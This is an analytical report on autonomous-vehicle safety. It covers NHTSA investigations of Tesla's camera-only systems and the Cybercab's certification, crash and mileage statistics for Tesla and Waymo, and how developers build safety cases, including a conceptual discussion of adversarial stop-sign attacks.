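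Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's can't show whether cars need radar, because the companies also differ in their software, maps and operating areas, among other things. A better test would use one car with cameras and radar, and run it with and without the radar data, retraining the software for each version to keep the comparison fair. The testers would place stationary vehicles in measured levels of fog, dust and glare, and record how often the car failed to stop, how often it braked unnecessarily and how fast it drove. Tesla would have a strong case if the camera-only version hit no more obstacles at similar speeds, but Waymo's claim would gain support if that version hit more or could avoid them only by driving very slowly. Tesla's records from before and after it removed radar, which NHTSA has requested, could provide some of this evidence, although the software changed during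 the same period.

### What a defect investigation can and can't find

A defect investigation usually starts with crashes and looks for a shared cause. For example, in its completed analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, NHTSA started with 956 crashes and excluded some, including 165 in which another vehicle was at fault and 131 for which the evidence was unclear. Among the rest, it identified 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path.

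The process can change cars already on the road. After meetings with NHTSA in late 2023, Tesla filed a recall that December, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). By the following May, NHTSA was investigating whether the recall's software update worked. Digital Trends reports that the agency's preliminary analysis had found crashes in cars that already had the update. But the process is slow. The Autopilot investigation began in August 2021, more than two years before the recall, according to Digital Trends. In the visibility case, three years have passed since the fatal crash.

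This method suits glare and fog because they affect many cars in many places, so similar crashes accumulate until somebody notices. A rare deliberate attack might happen once, and the report would probably describe a car that missed a stop sign or drifted out of its lane. An attack that diverted a car without causing a collision wouldn't produce a crash report.

Detecting degraded visibility wouldn't necessarily protect a car from an adversarial patch, because the patch can mislead the car while being sharp, well lit and easy to see. The investigation might partly cover a cruder attack, in which someone aims a bright lamp at a camera, because NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility includes light sources and doesn't require them to be natural.

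None of NHTSA's 24 questions is about deliberate outside interference. In one, the agency asks which forms of "misuse or abuse" Tesla considered, but in context this concerns how drivers behave. NHTSA requests video only of crashes in reduced visibility. An investigator who knew what to look for might spot a strange image on a sign or on the vehicle in front, but an attacker who needs the cameras to see that image would probably choose a clear day.

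## The Tesla Cybercab: certification and crash record

The Cybercab relies on cameras, like other Teslas, but it has no steering wheel or pedals, which is a legal problem because federal vehicle standards assume a driver who uses them. Tesla began paid rides in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of the two-seat cars. NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002 the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. An audit query checks whether a company has followed the rules, so NHTSA did not have to wait for a crash to open one.

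### What Tesla certified and what NHTSA asked

Under self-certification, Tesla needed no approval before the launch. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla told the agency that the Cybercab complied with "all applicable" Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The word "applicable" matters because a manufacturer can either build a car to meet a standard or decide that the standard doesn't apply to it. NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on such decisions. Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, reports that regulators investigate only certifications that they believe might break the rules.

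On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. An officer who signs a false or incomplete answer risks up to 15 years in prison, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). The agency asked about mirrors, dashboard warning lights and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. It also asked for the fleet's size, cities, and speed and road limits, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*.

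### The missing brake pedal

Tesla's hardest certification problem is probably FMVSS 135, the brake standard. As Primary Ignition points out, it requires a foot control for the service brakes, which slow a car in normal driving, and the Cybercab doesn't have one.

Tesla hasn't published its reasoning, but it may argue that a rule about pedals makes sense only for cars with human drivers. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zoox similarly described mirrors, wipers and a brake pedal as equipment for vehicles with human drivers. The US government largely agrees as a matter of policy. In June 2026 it proposed letting automated vehicles omit brake pedals, according to SlashGear's *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* (2026).

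The argument looks weak as a reading of the current rules. Primary Ignition reports that NHTSA had already said publicly that a manufacturer couldn't certify a vehicle to FMVSS 135 without a foot-operated brake. In a 2022 rule, the agency wrote that more changes to the standards would "likely be necessary" before companies could sell vehicles that only an ADS can drive, unless they held an exemption. If the pedal requirement didn't apply to such vehicles, NHTSA would have little reason to rewrite it, although agencies sometimes amend a rule just to remove doubt, so this last point isn't conclusive.

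NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls attached. Some Cybercabs have a steering wheel and pedals for testing, according to Tesla's guide for first responders. If Tesla relied on a temporary pedal to meet the brake standard and then removed the pedal, it may have broken the ban on disabling required safety equipment. If it certified the car without a pedal, it has to explain how the car meets the standard as written.

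The rule may change before anyone settles this. The Next Web expected NHTSA to adopt the brake proposal later in 2026, while Primary Ignition thought it unlikely to take effect before 2028. Until the agency finishes its work, existing standards "remain in force", as NHTSA said when it announced the audit.

### How Zoox's exemption differs

Zoox tried self-certification first, in 2022. NHTSA investigated, and its inspection found "multiple noncompliances", according to InsideEVs. Zoox agreed to seek an exemption after a standoff of about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*. In the meantime, NHTSA barred Zoox from charging for rides, so it could carry people only as a demonstration.

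The exemption falls under Part 555, which allows NHTSA to temporarily exempt a manufacturer from particular standards. NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, mirrors and wipers, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The legal basis was that Zoox's vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

Under the exemption, which is capped at 2,500 vehicles a year, Zoox can't sell the vehicles to the public, must keep its remote operators in the United States and must publish maps of where it operates, according to Carrier Management (2026). It must also report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. NHTSA issues "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the technology matures, and it can withdraw the exemption.

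So the exemption gives NHTSA continuing control over how Zoox's vehicles drive, even though the waived rules concern only equipment. By self-certifying, Tesla avoids both these conditions and the cap. The cap matters to Tesla because Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs. If NHTSA accepts the certification, Tesla could build a far larger fleet than Zoox, with fewer federal conditions on how the vehicles drive.

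### What outsiders can check

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer the Special Order, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla responded, but the public version is a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

Outsiders therefore can't tell which standards Tesla treated as inapplicable, how it tested the brakes or whether it used temporary controls. Public information includes NHTSA's questions, the car's lack of pedals and vehicle registrations. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that Texas listed 463 Cybercabs among 970 Tesla robotaxis on 25 October.

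Some of Tesla's answer may contain trade secrets, but it's hard to see how a legal argument about whether a brake rule applies would help a competitor build a car. Zoox's application shows more openness is possible. Its public file includes answers to NHTSA's questions, an owner's manual and an emergency guide, though Zoox kept some appendices confidential. NHTSA invited public comments before it decided.

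### What the federal standards test

Even if Tesla's certification is valid, it doesn't show that the Cybercab can drive. A car can pass the brake standard's test if it stops well once something applies the brakes, whether or not its software would detect a child in the road. The other standards in Zoox's exemption cover windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, glass and the protection of occupants in a crash.

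No federal standard yet covers the competence of an ADS. NHTSA's administrator told Reuters that he expects the agency to develop the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration, according to Carrier Management. The nearest existing rule is a 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking, which carmakers don't have to meet yet. It tests whether a car brakes for a vehicle or a pedestrian dummy ahead, which is a small part of driving.

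None of the standards tests whether a car resists an adversarial patch or takes its passenger to the right address. This applies to Waymo's and Zoox's vehicles as well as Tesla's. The outcome of a dispute over the brake pedal will not settle either question.

NHTSA can still use its powers over safety defects to act on bad driving afterwards. In July 2026, Zoox recalled its 105 vehicles because their software might not detect heavy smoke. Tesla may face a similar process over its robotaxis' speed near schools.

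### The school-zone petition

Members of the public can petition NHTSA to open a defect investigation. Petition DP26010, submitted on 23 September 2026, alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. It covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026). The evidence is three videos from social media, and NHTSA counts four incidents, none involving a crash or injury.

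The agency opened the file on 9 October and was still reviewing the reports later that month. It hasn't opened an investigation, and has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition. Four incidents are too few to establish how often the cars speed, but they could justify asking Tesla for its speed records near schools, which would show this directly. Speeding near schools is dangerous even if nobody has been hit, and without a crash it wouldn't appear in crash reports.

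### What the crash reports contain

The federal crash-reporting order covers only crashes that happened while an ADS or a Level 2 system was active or within 30 seconds afterwards. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal about the order's limits. The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so the federal data alone can't provide a crash rate. The senators also want reports of traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles, but they didn't ask for reports of wrong destinations.

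By November, federal files listed eight Cybercab crashes, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written with AI and edited by staff. Four involved the robotaxi service in Austin. One car with a safety monitor aboard drove into a large, water-filled pothole at 5 mph. Another, carrying a passenger, drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb at up to 3 mph. In the other two, another vehicle hit a stationary Cybercab. Nobody was hurt in the four crashes.

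The kerb incident is worrying despite the low speed, because the car failed to stay on the drivable surface and a pedestrian on that pavement might have been in its way.

The other four crashes involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, and Tesla's driver-assistance system was active in each. In Philadelphia, a Cybercab travelling at 53 mph collided with a car, and the report lists the outcome as unknown. Crashes in Austin and in Lehi, Utah, each caused a minor injury, one of which required hospital treatment. A crash in Tampa involving a stationary Cybercab caused only property damage. Tesla redacted the descriptions of all four crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the test driver or somebody else was responsible.

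The federal file for automated driving held 43 crash reports for Tesla's whole robotaxi service, up from 22 in July. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. The low speeds suggest that most of the crashes were minor, but they do not show how the cars would handle faster roads.

Dividing the 43 reports by Tesla's driverless mileage would not give a valid crash rate, because some reports involved cars with safety monitors, whose miles Tesla leaves out. Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead, because robotaxi companies report contacts so slight that a human driver might not mention them to an insurer. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, calculated one crash per 55,000 miles from nine crashes in 2025, when every car had a monitor. The human figure was one police-reported crash per 500,000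 miles, or one per 200,000 after a correction for unreported crashes.

### Tesla's 3.11 million miles

Tesla is the public's only source for driverless mileage. Its October 2026 safety report gives a total of 3.11 million miles from 22 January to 18 October, 68 percent of them in Austin. Tesla counted no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists during that period. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

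The total leaves out all miles with a safety monitor, including those driven by the San Francisco Bay Area service, and all miles driven by Cybercabs with steering wheels. This is reasonable in a report on driverless operation, since a human might have prevented crashes on those miles. It also means the two Cybercab crashes with injuries are left out.

"Driverless" is a slightly too generous label for the rest, because Tesla includes crashes in which a remote operator had taken control. Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab is already under NHTSA investigation after launch* notes that one such operator crashed a robotaxi earlier in 2026. Tesla deserves credit for including these crashes, but any miles that remote staff drove are not evidence about the ADS.

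According to Tesla Mag, Tesla counts injuries only from collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla Mag gives the example of an excluded crash in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. A fair comparison with the usual human benchmarks has to include this crash, even though the robotaxi seems blameless, because those benchmarks count a vehicle in an injury crash regardless of who caused it.

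About two-thirds of the miles also came in the last six and a half weeks, since Tesla had announced 380,000 by late July and one million by 3 September, according to Teslarati. Tesla didn't disclose at the September launch how many miles the Cybercab had driven. The record therefore mixes two vehicles and probably several software versions.

### What zero injuries can establish

If injury crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of having none in *m* million miles is e^(−*rm*). The 95 percent upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent, or 2.996/*m*. For 3.11 million miles without an injury crash, the bound is about 0.96 injury crashes per million miles.

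A suitable human benchmark is Waymo's estimate that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. The estimate covers surface streets but not freeways, and is adjusted for unreported crashes. At that rate, human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes over Tesla's mileage.

Counting the excluded hospital case raises Tesla's rate to 0.32 per million miles and the upper bound to 1.52, which is still less than half the human rate. Even four injury crashes would have been significantly fewer than ten at the 5 percent level. So the record is fairly good evidence that Tesla's robotaxis have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, if Tesla's mileage figure is right and its definition doesn't exclude several more cases.

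The benchmark is an imperfect match for Tesla's service because Waymo adjusted it to the parts of Austin where its own cars drive, and nearly a third of Tesla's miles were in other cities. Humans also crash more often late at night, when Tesla's service was mostly closed.

Tesla's record is much less informative about rarer or more serious harm:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 3.11 million miles | Chance of none at the human rate | Miles without an event needed to show a lower rate |
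|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.25 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 0.53 | 59% | 18 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 0.03 | 97% | 280 million |

The death rate is a rough national one. It divides NHTSA's estimate of 17,140 road deaths in the first half of 2025, as reported by the website Safe Self Drive, by half of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2022. City streets may have a different rate. Still, Tesla would need about 90 times its October mileage without a death to show that its cars kill fewer people than average drivers do. With one death, it would need about 440 million miles.

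Tesla's claim about pedestrians and cyclists has the same weakness. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have hit an average of 0.52 of them over this distance, which means human drivers would also have hit none about 59 percent of the time.

The record is even weaker evidence of safety in specific conditions. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain. No injuries occurred in those miles, but the upper bound is still about 27 injury crashes per million miles, eight times the Austin benchmark for all weather. The report provides even less evidence of safety in the fog and dust covered by NHTSA's visibility investigation, EA26002.

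### Waymo's larger record

Waymo has a much longer record and explains its method in more detail. Its comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95 percent.

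Waymo counts every injury crash in which something hit its car, whoever was at fault, except when the car was properly parked. It takes the human rates from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The company publishes the data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. Its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. The newer figures use the same approach but have not been peer-reviewed.

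One objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, still under review when Waymo described it, covered 25 million miles and found 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers of recent models. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk drivers, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't yet compare its cars with sober drivers on the same basis.

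The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones in 2026, and doesn't adjust for time of day. It combines data from several years of software versions, so an overall improvement could hide a problem in a recent one.

Even Waymo doesn't claim a lower death rate than human drivers, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistical test. At the national rate used above, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, so Waymo is only now approaching the mileage at which zero deaths would be meaningful evidence of a lower rate.

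Tesla hasn't driven enough miles without a driver to establish whether it or Waymo is safer. In Austin, Waymo had about 11 injury crashes in 21 million miles, or 0.52 per million, with an upper bound of about 0.86. Counting the hospital case, Tesla's point estimate is lower at 0.32 per million, but its upper bound of 1.52 is nearly three times Waymo's measured rate.

### Clean miles and untried attacks

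A long record without injuries is weak evidence that the cars can withstand deliberate deception. If nobody has attacked them, the record would be the same whether an attack would always fail or always succeed. Similarly, stopping correctly at thousands of ordinary stop signs can't show how a car would respond to one with stickers on it.

Testers can learn how often an attack works only by carrying it out under controlled conditions. If 60 independent attempts all failed, the attack's true success rate would probably be below about 5 percent. Those attempts would be better evidence about that attack than Waymo's 271 million miles. A different attack or a software update would require a new test.

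## How developers argue that a driverless car is safe

A developer has to decide that its cars are safe before they have driven enough miles to show it. In the United States, it also chooses its own test for safety. In its ruling on Zoox's exemption, NHTSA acknowledged that there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Several developers therefore write safety cases, and some publish part of their reasoning.

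Zoox released its framework in August 2026, as it began charging for rides in Las Vegas. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver can't correct its mistakes from inside. Waymo, by contrast, drove millions of supervised miles before it removed its drivers. Qi Hommes, who leads system design at Zoox, said the company had to rely more on analysis and simulation than on "just driving a lot of miles", according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*.

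### From a list of hazards to one number

Zoox (2026) starts by identifying what could go wrong, using several established methods that suit different kinds of problems. In failure modes and effects analysis, its engineers examine what happens if each part fails, one at a time. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly, as when a remote assistant approves a route based on an outdated picture. Zoox uses the results to decide which parts need a backup and which situations to test.

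Zoox then estimates how many miles its fleet will drive per collision, per injury and per death. It estimates the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the operations separately, then adds them up. For example, if the software caused one injury per 2 million miles, and vehicle faults and operating errors each caused one per 10 million miles, the rates would be 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 injuries per million miles. The total would be 0.7 injuries per million miles, or about one injury every 1.4 million miles.

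Zoox bases its safety limit on human drivers. It takes national data on crashes and mileage, adjusts them for the speeds of the roads its robotaxis use, and requires the estimate for its own cars to be "significantly safer". The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox doesn't define "significantly" or publish its current estimate, so outsiders who follow the method still can't check whether the cars meet the limit.

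Zoox accepts that a good average can hide rare failures. It keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies, many involving pedestrians or cyclists, in which the robotaxi has to do at least as well as a normal human driver. It also tracks near misses and traffic violations.

### How far simulation can replace miles

Zoox runs two kinds of simulation. In the synthetic kind, an optimisation program varies the conditions of a scenario to find collisions, such as a cyclist's speed or the moment the cyclist appears from behind a van. This search produces far more crashes than real traffic does, so Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet meets each situation. If the robotaxi crashes in 1 percent of the runs of a situation that the fleet meets once every 100,000 miles, that situation adds one collision per 10 million miles to the estimate.

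Zoox also runs its latest software on recordings of real drives, prioritising rare and dangerous moments. The scenes are realistic, but a common weakness of replay is that recorded drivers can't react to the new software unless the simulator models their behaviour. For example, the driver behind won't respond if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did.

Scenes that are hard for the car's sensors are also hard to simulate accurately, so Zoox stages some of them on a closed course. Before approving a release, it also tests the software on public roads in ordinary cars fitted with its system, with human drivers watching. The Robot Report's claim that Zoox's robotaxis need to learn "almost everything about driving from simulation" is therefore exaggerated. But the test cars aren't the robotaxi, so these road tests are better evidence about the software than about the complete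 vehicle.

Hommes told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving had given Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. This is plausible for minor collisions, which are common enough to compare with a forecast. But average human drivers would cause only about 0.03 deaths over that distance, so the mileage can't justify the same confidence about deaths. That estimate has to rest almost entirely on simulation and on models of how crashes injure people.

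The smoke recall of July 2026 also shows the limits of the method. Zoox issued the recall after one of its robotaxis drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web, and it was the company's fourth software recall in about 13 months. Either Zoox's hazard analysis had overlooked heavy smoke, or its tests for smoke were too easy. Four recalls are a reason to doubt that the analysis finds most hazards before launch, though they don't discredit the whole approach, which includes finding and fixing faults in service.

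### Who decides, and on what basis

Zoox updates its estimate before any safety-relevant change to its software, hardware or operating procedures, and makes the change only if the total meets the target. The total includes mistakes by Zoox's remote staff and failures of the tools they use. Zoox can also restrict or ground the fleet if an unexpected risk appears later.

Waymo judges a release by twelve criteria rather than a single total, as *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes. One compares the car's predicted collision rate with that of human drivers. Another compares how the car handles conflicts that other road users start with how a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver would handle them. Others cover traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians, cybersecurity, and cars that stop improperly or get stranded.

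The person responsible for each method reports on the release, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also limit how many miles the fleet drives, or introduce the software in some cities first.

Favarò and her colleagues at Waymo write that a fully quantitative sum of such different risks is "not currently achievable". Hommes says that Zoox calculates such a sum and that she believes nobody else does. Waymo seems right to doubt its precision. Engineers can measure how often a sensor fails, but they will struggle to estimate how often a tired assistant will approve a bad route, and a poor estimate of any large risk makes the total unreliable. However, managers under pressure to launch will find it harder to argue with Zoox's fixed limit than with a mixed set of reports. Waymo has no rule that failing one criterion blocks a release,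 although single events have blocked some in the past.

### Outside review

Waymo (2025) announced that the testing firm TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme over several months. The auditors read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to find out whether they followed those policies. They concluded that the programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance arguments, and a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. They also spent several days observing Waymo's remote assistance.

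This is useful evidence that Waymo builds its arguments carefully and that the process exists outside its papers, but not that the arguments are correct. An auditor who never tests how the car responds to a stop sign can still confirm that someone justified each claim about stop signs.

### What Tesla has published

Tesla's most relevant publication, *Article 39*, is about cars with a driver. It is a dashboard supporting a request for European approval of supervised FSD. Tesla reports that cars using supervised FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It also reports more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99 percent.

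Tesla says that its fleet comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Drivers may switch FSD on mainly when the driving is easy, which would make it look safer than it is. The fixed routes partly address this. At intersections the pass rate was 99.2 percent, so about one test in 125 failed. That failure rate may be acceptable with an attentive driver but could be a serious problem without one, depending on what went wrong.

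Tesla also argues that FSD shouldn't be judged only by how well it carries out manoeuvres, because driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over also help make it safe. By that reasoning, the results can't show that the same software is safe in a driverless Cybercab. When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, listed Tesla's release criteria among the things outsiders didn't know. Tesla's October 2026 report on driverless miles gives outcomes, which can't replace a safety argument made before launch.

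### A worked branch: "the car obeys stop signs"

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes the format that Waymo uses. Each entry gives the context, the argument and the evidence, followed by the limitations and the alternatives that Waymo rejected. For every criterion, Waymo has to show that the criterion is reasonable and provide credible evidence that the car meets it.

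The example below applies this approach to an imaginary car with cameras and a stored map. The context is one city, speeds up to 45 mph and one software version. The criterion is at most one failure per 100,000 stop signs.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement matches the law | A legal review, translated into tests | The review missed no relevant rule |
| The cameras detect the sign in time | Labelled recordings and closed-course tests with faded or partly hidden signs | Signs on the road resemble those in the tests |
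| The map supplies signs that the cameras miss | A survey comparing the map with the streets | Camera errors and map errors are independent |
| The car stops at the line once it knows about the sign | Closed-loop simulation and braking tests | The simulated brakes and road surface behave like real ones |
| Staff notice if performance gets worse | Rates of missed signs in fleet data | The data reveal the signs that the car missed |

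Suppose the cameras miss one sign in 1,000 and the map lacks one in 500. If the errors are independent, the cameras and map together miss one sign in 500,000, which easily meets the criterion as long as the brakes and the planning software add few failures. The developers might list as a limitation that the branch excludes stop signs held by road workers. They might also record that they rejected relying on the map alone because it would fail at temporary signs.

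### The same branch with an attacker

If someone uses stickers to hide one of the signs from the cameras, the claims about the brakes and the law in this branch of the argument still hold. But the assumption that signs on the road resemble the test signs fails, because the attacker designed this one to be different.

When the cameras can't detect the sign, the car depends on the map. Even if the map is as accurate as the survey found, the chance that the car misses the sign rises from one in 500,000 to one in 500. An attacker can also defeat the map by choosing a temporary sign that isn't on it. The camera and map errors are then no longer independent, because the attacker has picked a place where both occur.

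Monitoring may also fail. If a car doesn't detect a sign, the failure goes unrecorded unless the map or a person reviewing the video shows that the sign was there. The reviewer might also mistake the stickers for graffiti and classify the case as ordinary vandalism.

If someone altered one sign in 10,000 and the map was a working backup, this branch of the safety argument would still meet its criterion on average. The overall failure rate would rise only from one in 500,000 to about one in 455,000. A fleet-wide average is therefore the wrong criterion for an attack. Waymo argues for judging individual events as well as totals, and by that standard one predictable failure at one corner could be unacceptable.

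To repair this branch of the argument, the developer would have to add a claim such as "the car still stops when an attacker who knows the vision model has covered up to a quarter of the sign". The evidence would come from people trying, within those limits, to keep the car from stopping.

Zoox's published framework contains no such claim and doesn't mention attackers, though Zoox may handle security in a separate process. Its main estimate can hardly account for attacks, because Zoox weights simulated crashes by how often its fleet has encountered such situations on the road. A deception that the fleet has never encountered gets almost no weight, even if it would work every time. Zoox could add deceptive images to its set of rare emergencies, which doesn't depend on how often they occur. Its search for the worst traffic conditions already resembles an attacker's search, but as described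 it varies driving scenarios, not camera images.

Zoox's robotaxi also has a collision checker that uses its own perception to assess whether a planned path is safe, and intervenes if it isn't. If a sticker misled the main software, the checker might still detect crossing traffic, but it wouldn't prevent a safe turn into the wrong street. Such a turn also wouldn't affect the main estimate, which counts only harm from collisions.

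### Where deception falls between the standards

Developers often support a safety case by citing standards. Five standards are relevant here, but none neatly covers the case of a stop sign with stickers on it.

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, including design errors. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the harm could occur, and whether the people involved could avoid it. The rating determines how rigorously they must develop and test the relevant parts. Waymo's 2023 paper uses the 2018 edition and notes that experts were still discussing how to count a driverless car's own ability to avoid harm. The stickers do not cause a fault in this sense, because the camera and the computer still work as designed.

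ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm from foreseeable misuse and from systems that have no fault but aren't good enough for the situation. The 2022 edition calls for developers to find the conditions that trigger bad behaviour, such as low sun or a faded sign. A model that stickers can fool has a performance limit, but the standard leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards, and its methods work best for conditions that occur at some natural rate.

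ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, does cover deliberate attacks. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, trace the possible paths of attack, and rate how feasible each one is and how much harm it would do. Harm includes disruption to the vehicle's operation and loss of privacy as well as danger to people, so taking a passenger to the wrong place without a crash could count. However, the standard is about the security of a car's electronics, so engineers who use it tend to look for ways in through radio links, diagnostic ports or software updates. The stickers don't require a break-in, because the camera receives light from the sign in the normal way.

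ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for a learned model, show that the training and test data suit its task, and keep checking the model in use. A requirement that small changes to a sign mustn't change the car's decision would fit most naturally in this standard. But a developer could test that requirement with random dirt and rain, and the model might still fail when a sign has stickers optimised to fool it.

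UL 4600 sets out what a safety case should address. Favarò and colleagues, who used its 2022 edition, describe it as a minimum set of topics that leaves developers free to structure the argument. It could bring the other four together, with evidence from both the security team and the team that trains the vision model supporting a single claim about camera deception. It doesn't specify how well a system must resist adversarial patches.

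A company's internal divisions can widen this gap. Waymo's 2025 criteria assign cybersecurity to the "architectural" layer, which covers the vehicle's basic design, including its sensors and computers, and obeying traffic rules to the "behavioural" layer. An image that makes a car drive through a stop sign concerns both layers. The 2023 paper includes malicious attacks among the possible triggers of harm, alongside faults and performance limits, and warns against matching each standard to one kind of hazard. Waymo's method can therefore cover attacks that deceive a camera, but both papers describe methods and don't show whether Waymo has tested such an attack.

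Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, makes a similar division in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). The report places testing of the driving system under "Ensure Proficiency" and cybersecurity under "Operate with Resilience".

A claim that a car complies with any of these standards is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tried to deceive its cameras in testing. A regulator would learn more from the threat model and the test results.

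### Do these methods suit learned systems?

Some researchers think the standards are a poor fit for driving systems that use machine learning, even when nobody attacks those systems. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Lars Ullrich and colleagues argue that traditional automotive standards can't handle the opacity of machine learning, which makes failures hard to predict. They want regulators to use data to monitor these systems throughout a vehicle's life. Milin Patel and colleagues question how useful SOTIF is for systems that can behave unpredictably, and criticise existing studies for relying on narrow examples and particular datasets.

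ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace safety requirements to the parts of the system that implement them, which can be difficult with an end-to-end model. An engineer can trace "apply the brakes within a tenth of a second" to specific components and lines of code, but may find no specific part of the model that implements "recognise stop signs".

Waymo judges its cars by their behaviour. It describes its criteria as independent of any particular technology, because a tester can measure whether a car stops at a sign without knowing how the car recognised it. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that the company calls the resulting decisions "demonstrably safe". Tesla goes further and argues that its neural network is incompatible with traditional rules-based regulation. It offers collision rates and road tests instead.

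Testing how a driverless car behaves, without examining how its model works, is a good way to argue that it is safe in ordinary driving, since human drivers are tested the same way. The argument is much less convincing when someone tries to deceive the car, because two signs that look almost the same to a person can produce opposite outputs from a learned model.

### Developers as authors of their own arguments

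Axios notes that publishing a safety case doesn't prove that a robotaxi is safe, because the case reflects the company's own methods and assumptions. The people who write safety cases also tend to collect favourable evidence. Favarò and colleagues take this criticism from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned in 2020 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias.

Waymo's precautions partly address this objection. Authors have to write down the weaknesses of an argument in columns for limitations and rejected alternatives. The lead authors are safety specialists who didn't develop the methods they describe, and another internal reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. In 2021 the company proposed that US manufacturers certify their own safety cases as a first step in regulation, which would make its precautions even more important. Other countries have begun to require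 a safety case by law.

Secrecy makes outside criticism harder. Favarò and colleagues leave numerical targets out of the 2025 paper and argue that the industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, about their remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Outsiders need that figure to judge, for example, whether Zoox has realistically estimated the risk from its remote staff.

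The developers reply that they already publish more than they are required to. Waymo (2025) claims to be the first company in the industry to share this much detail about its safety processes, and Axios credits Zoox with giving regulators and academics something concrete to examine. Both points are fair, and describing a method without giving results is still more useful than only saying the car is safe.

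Developers also have a good reason to keep some security evidence private, since publishing an adversarial patch that works would help attackers. This doesn't justify withholding everything. A company could state what it assumed an attacker knew and could do, how many attacks its testers tried, and how many succeeded, without revealing any images.

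## UN, European and British approval rules

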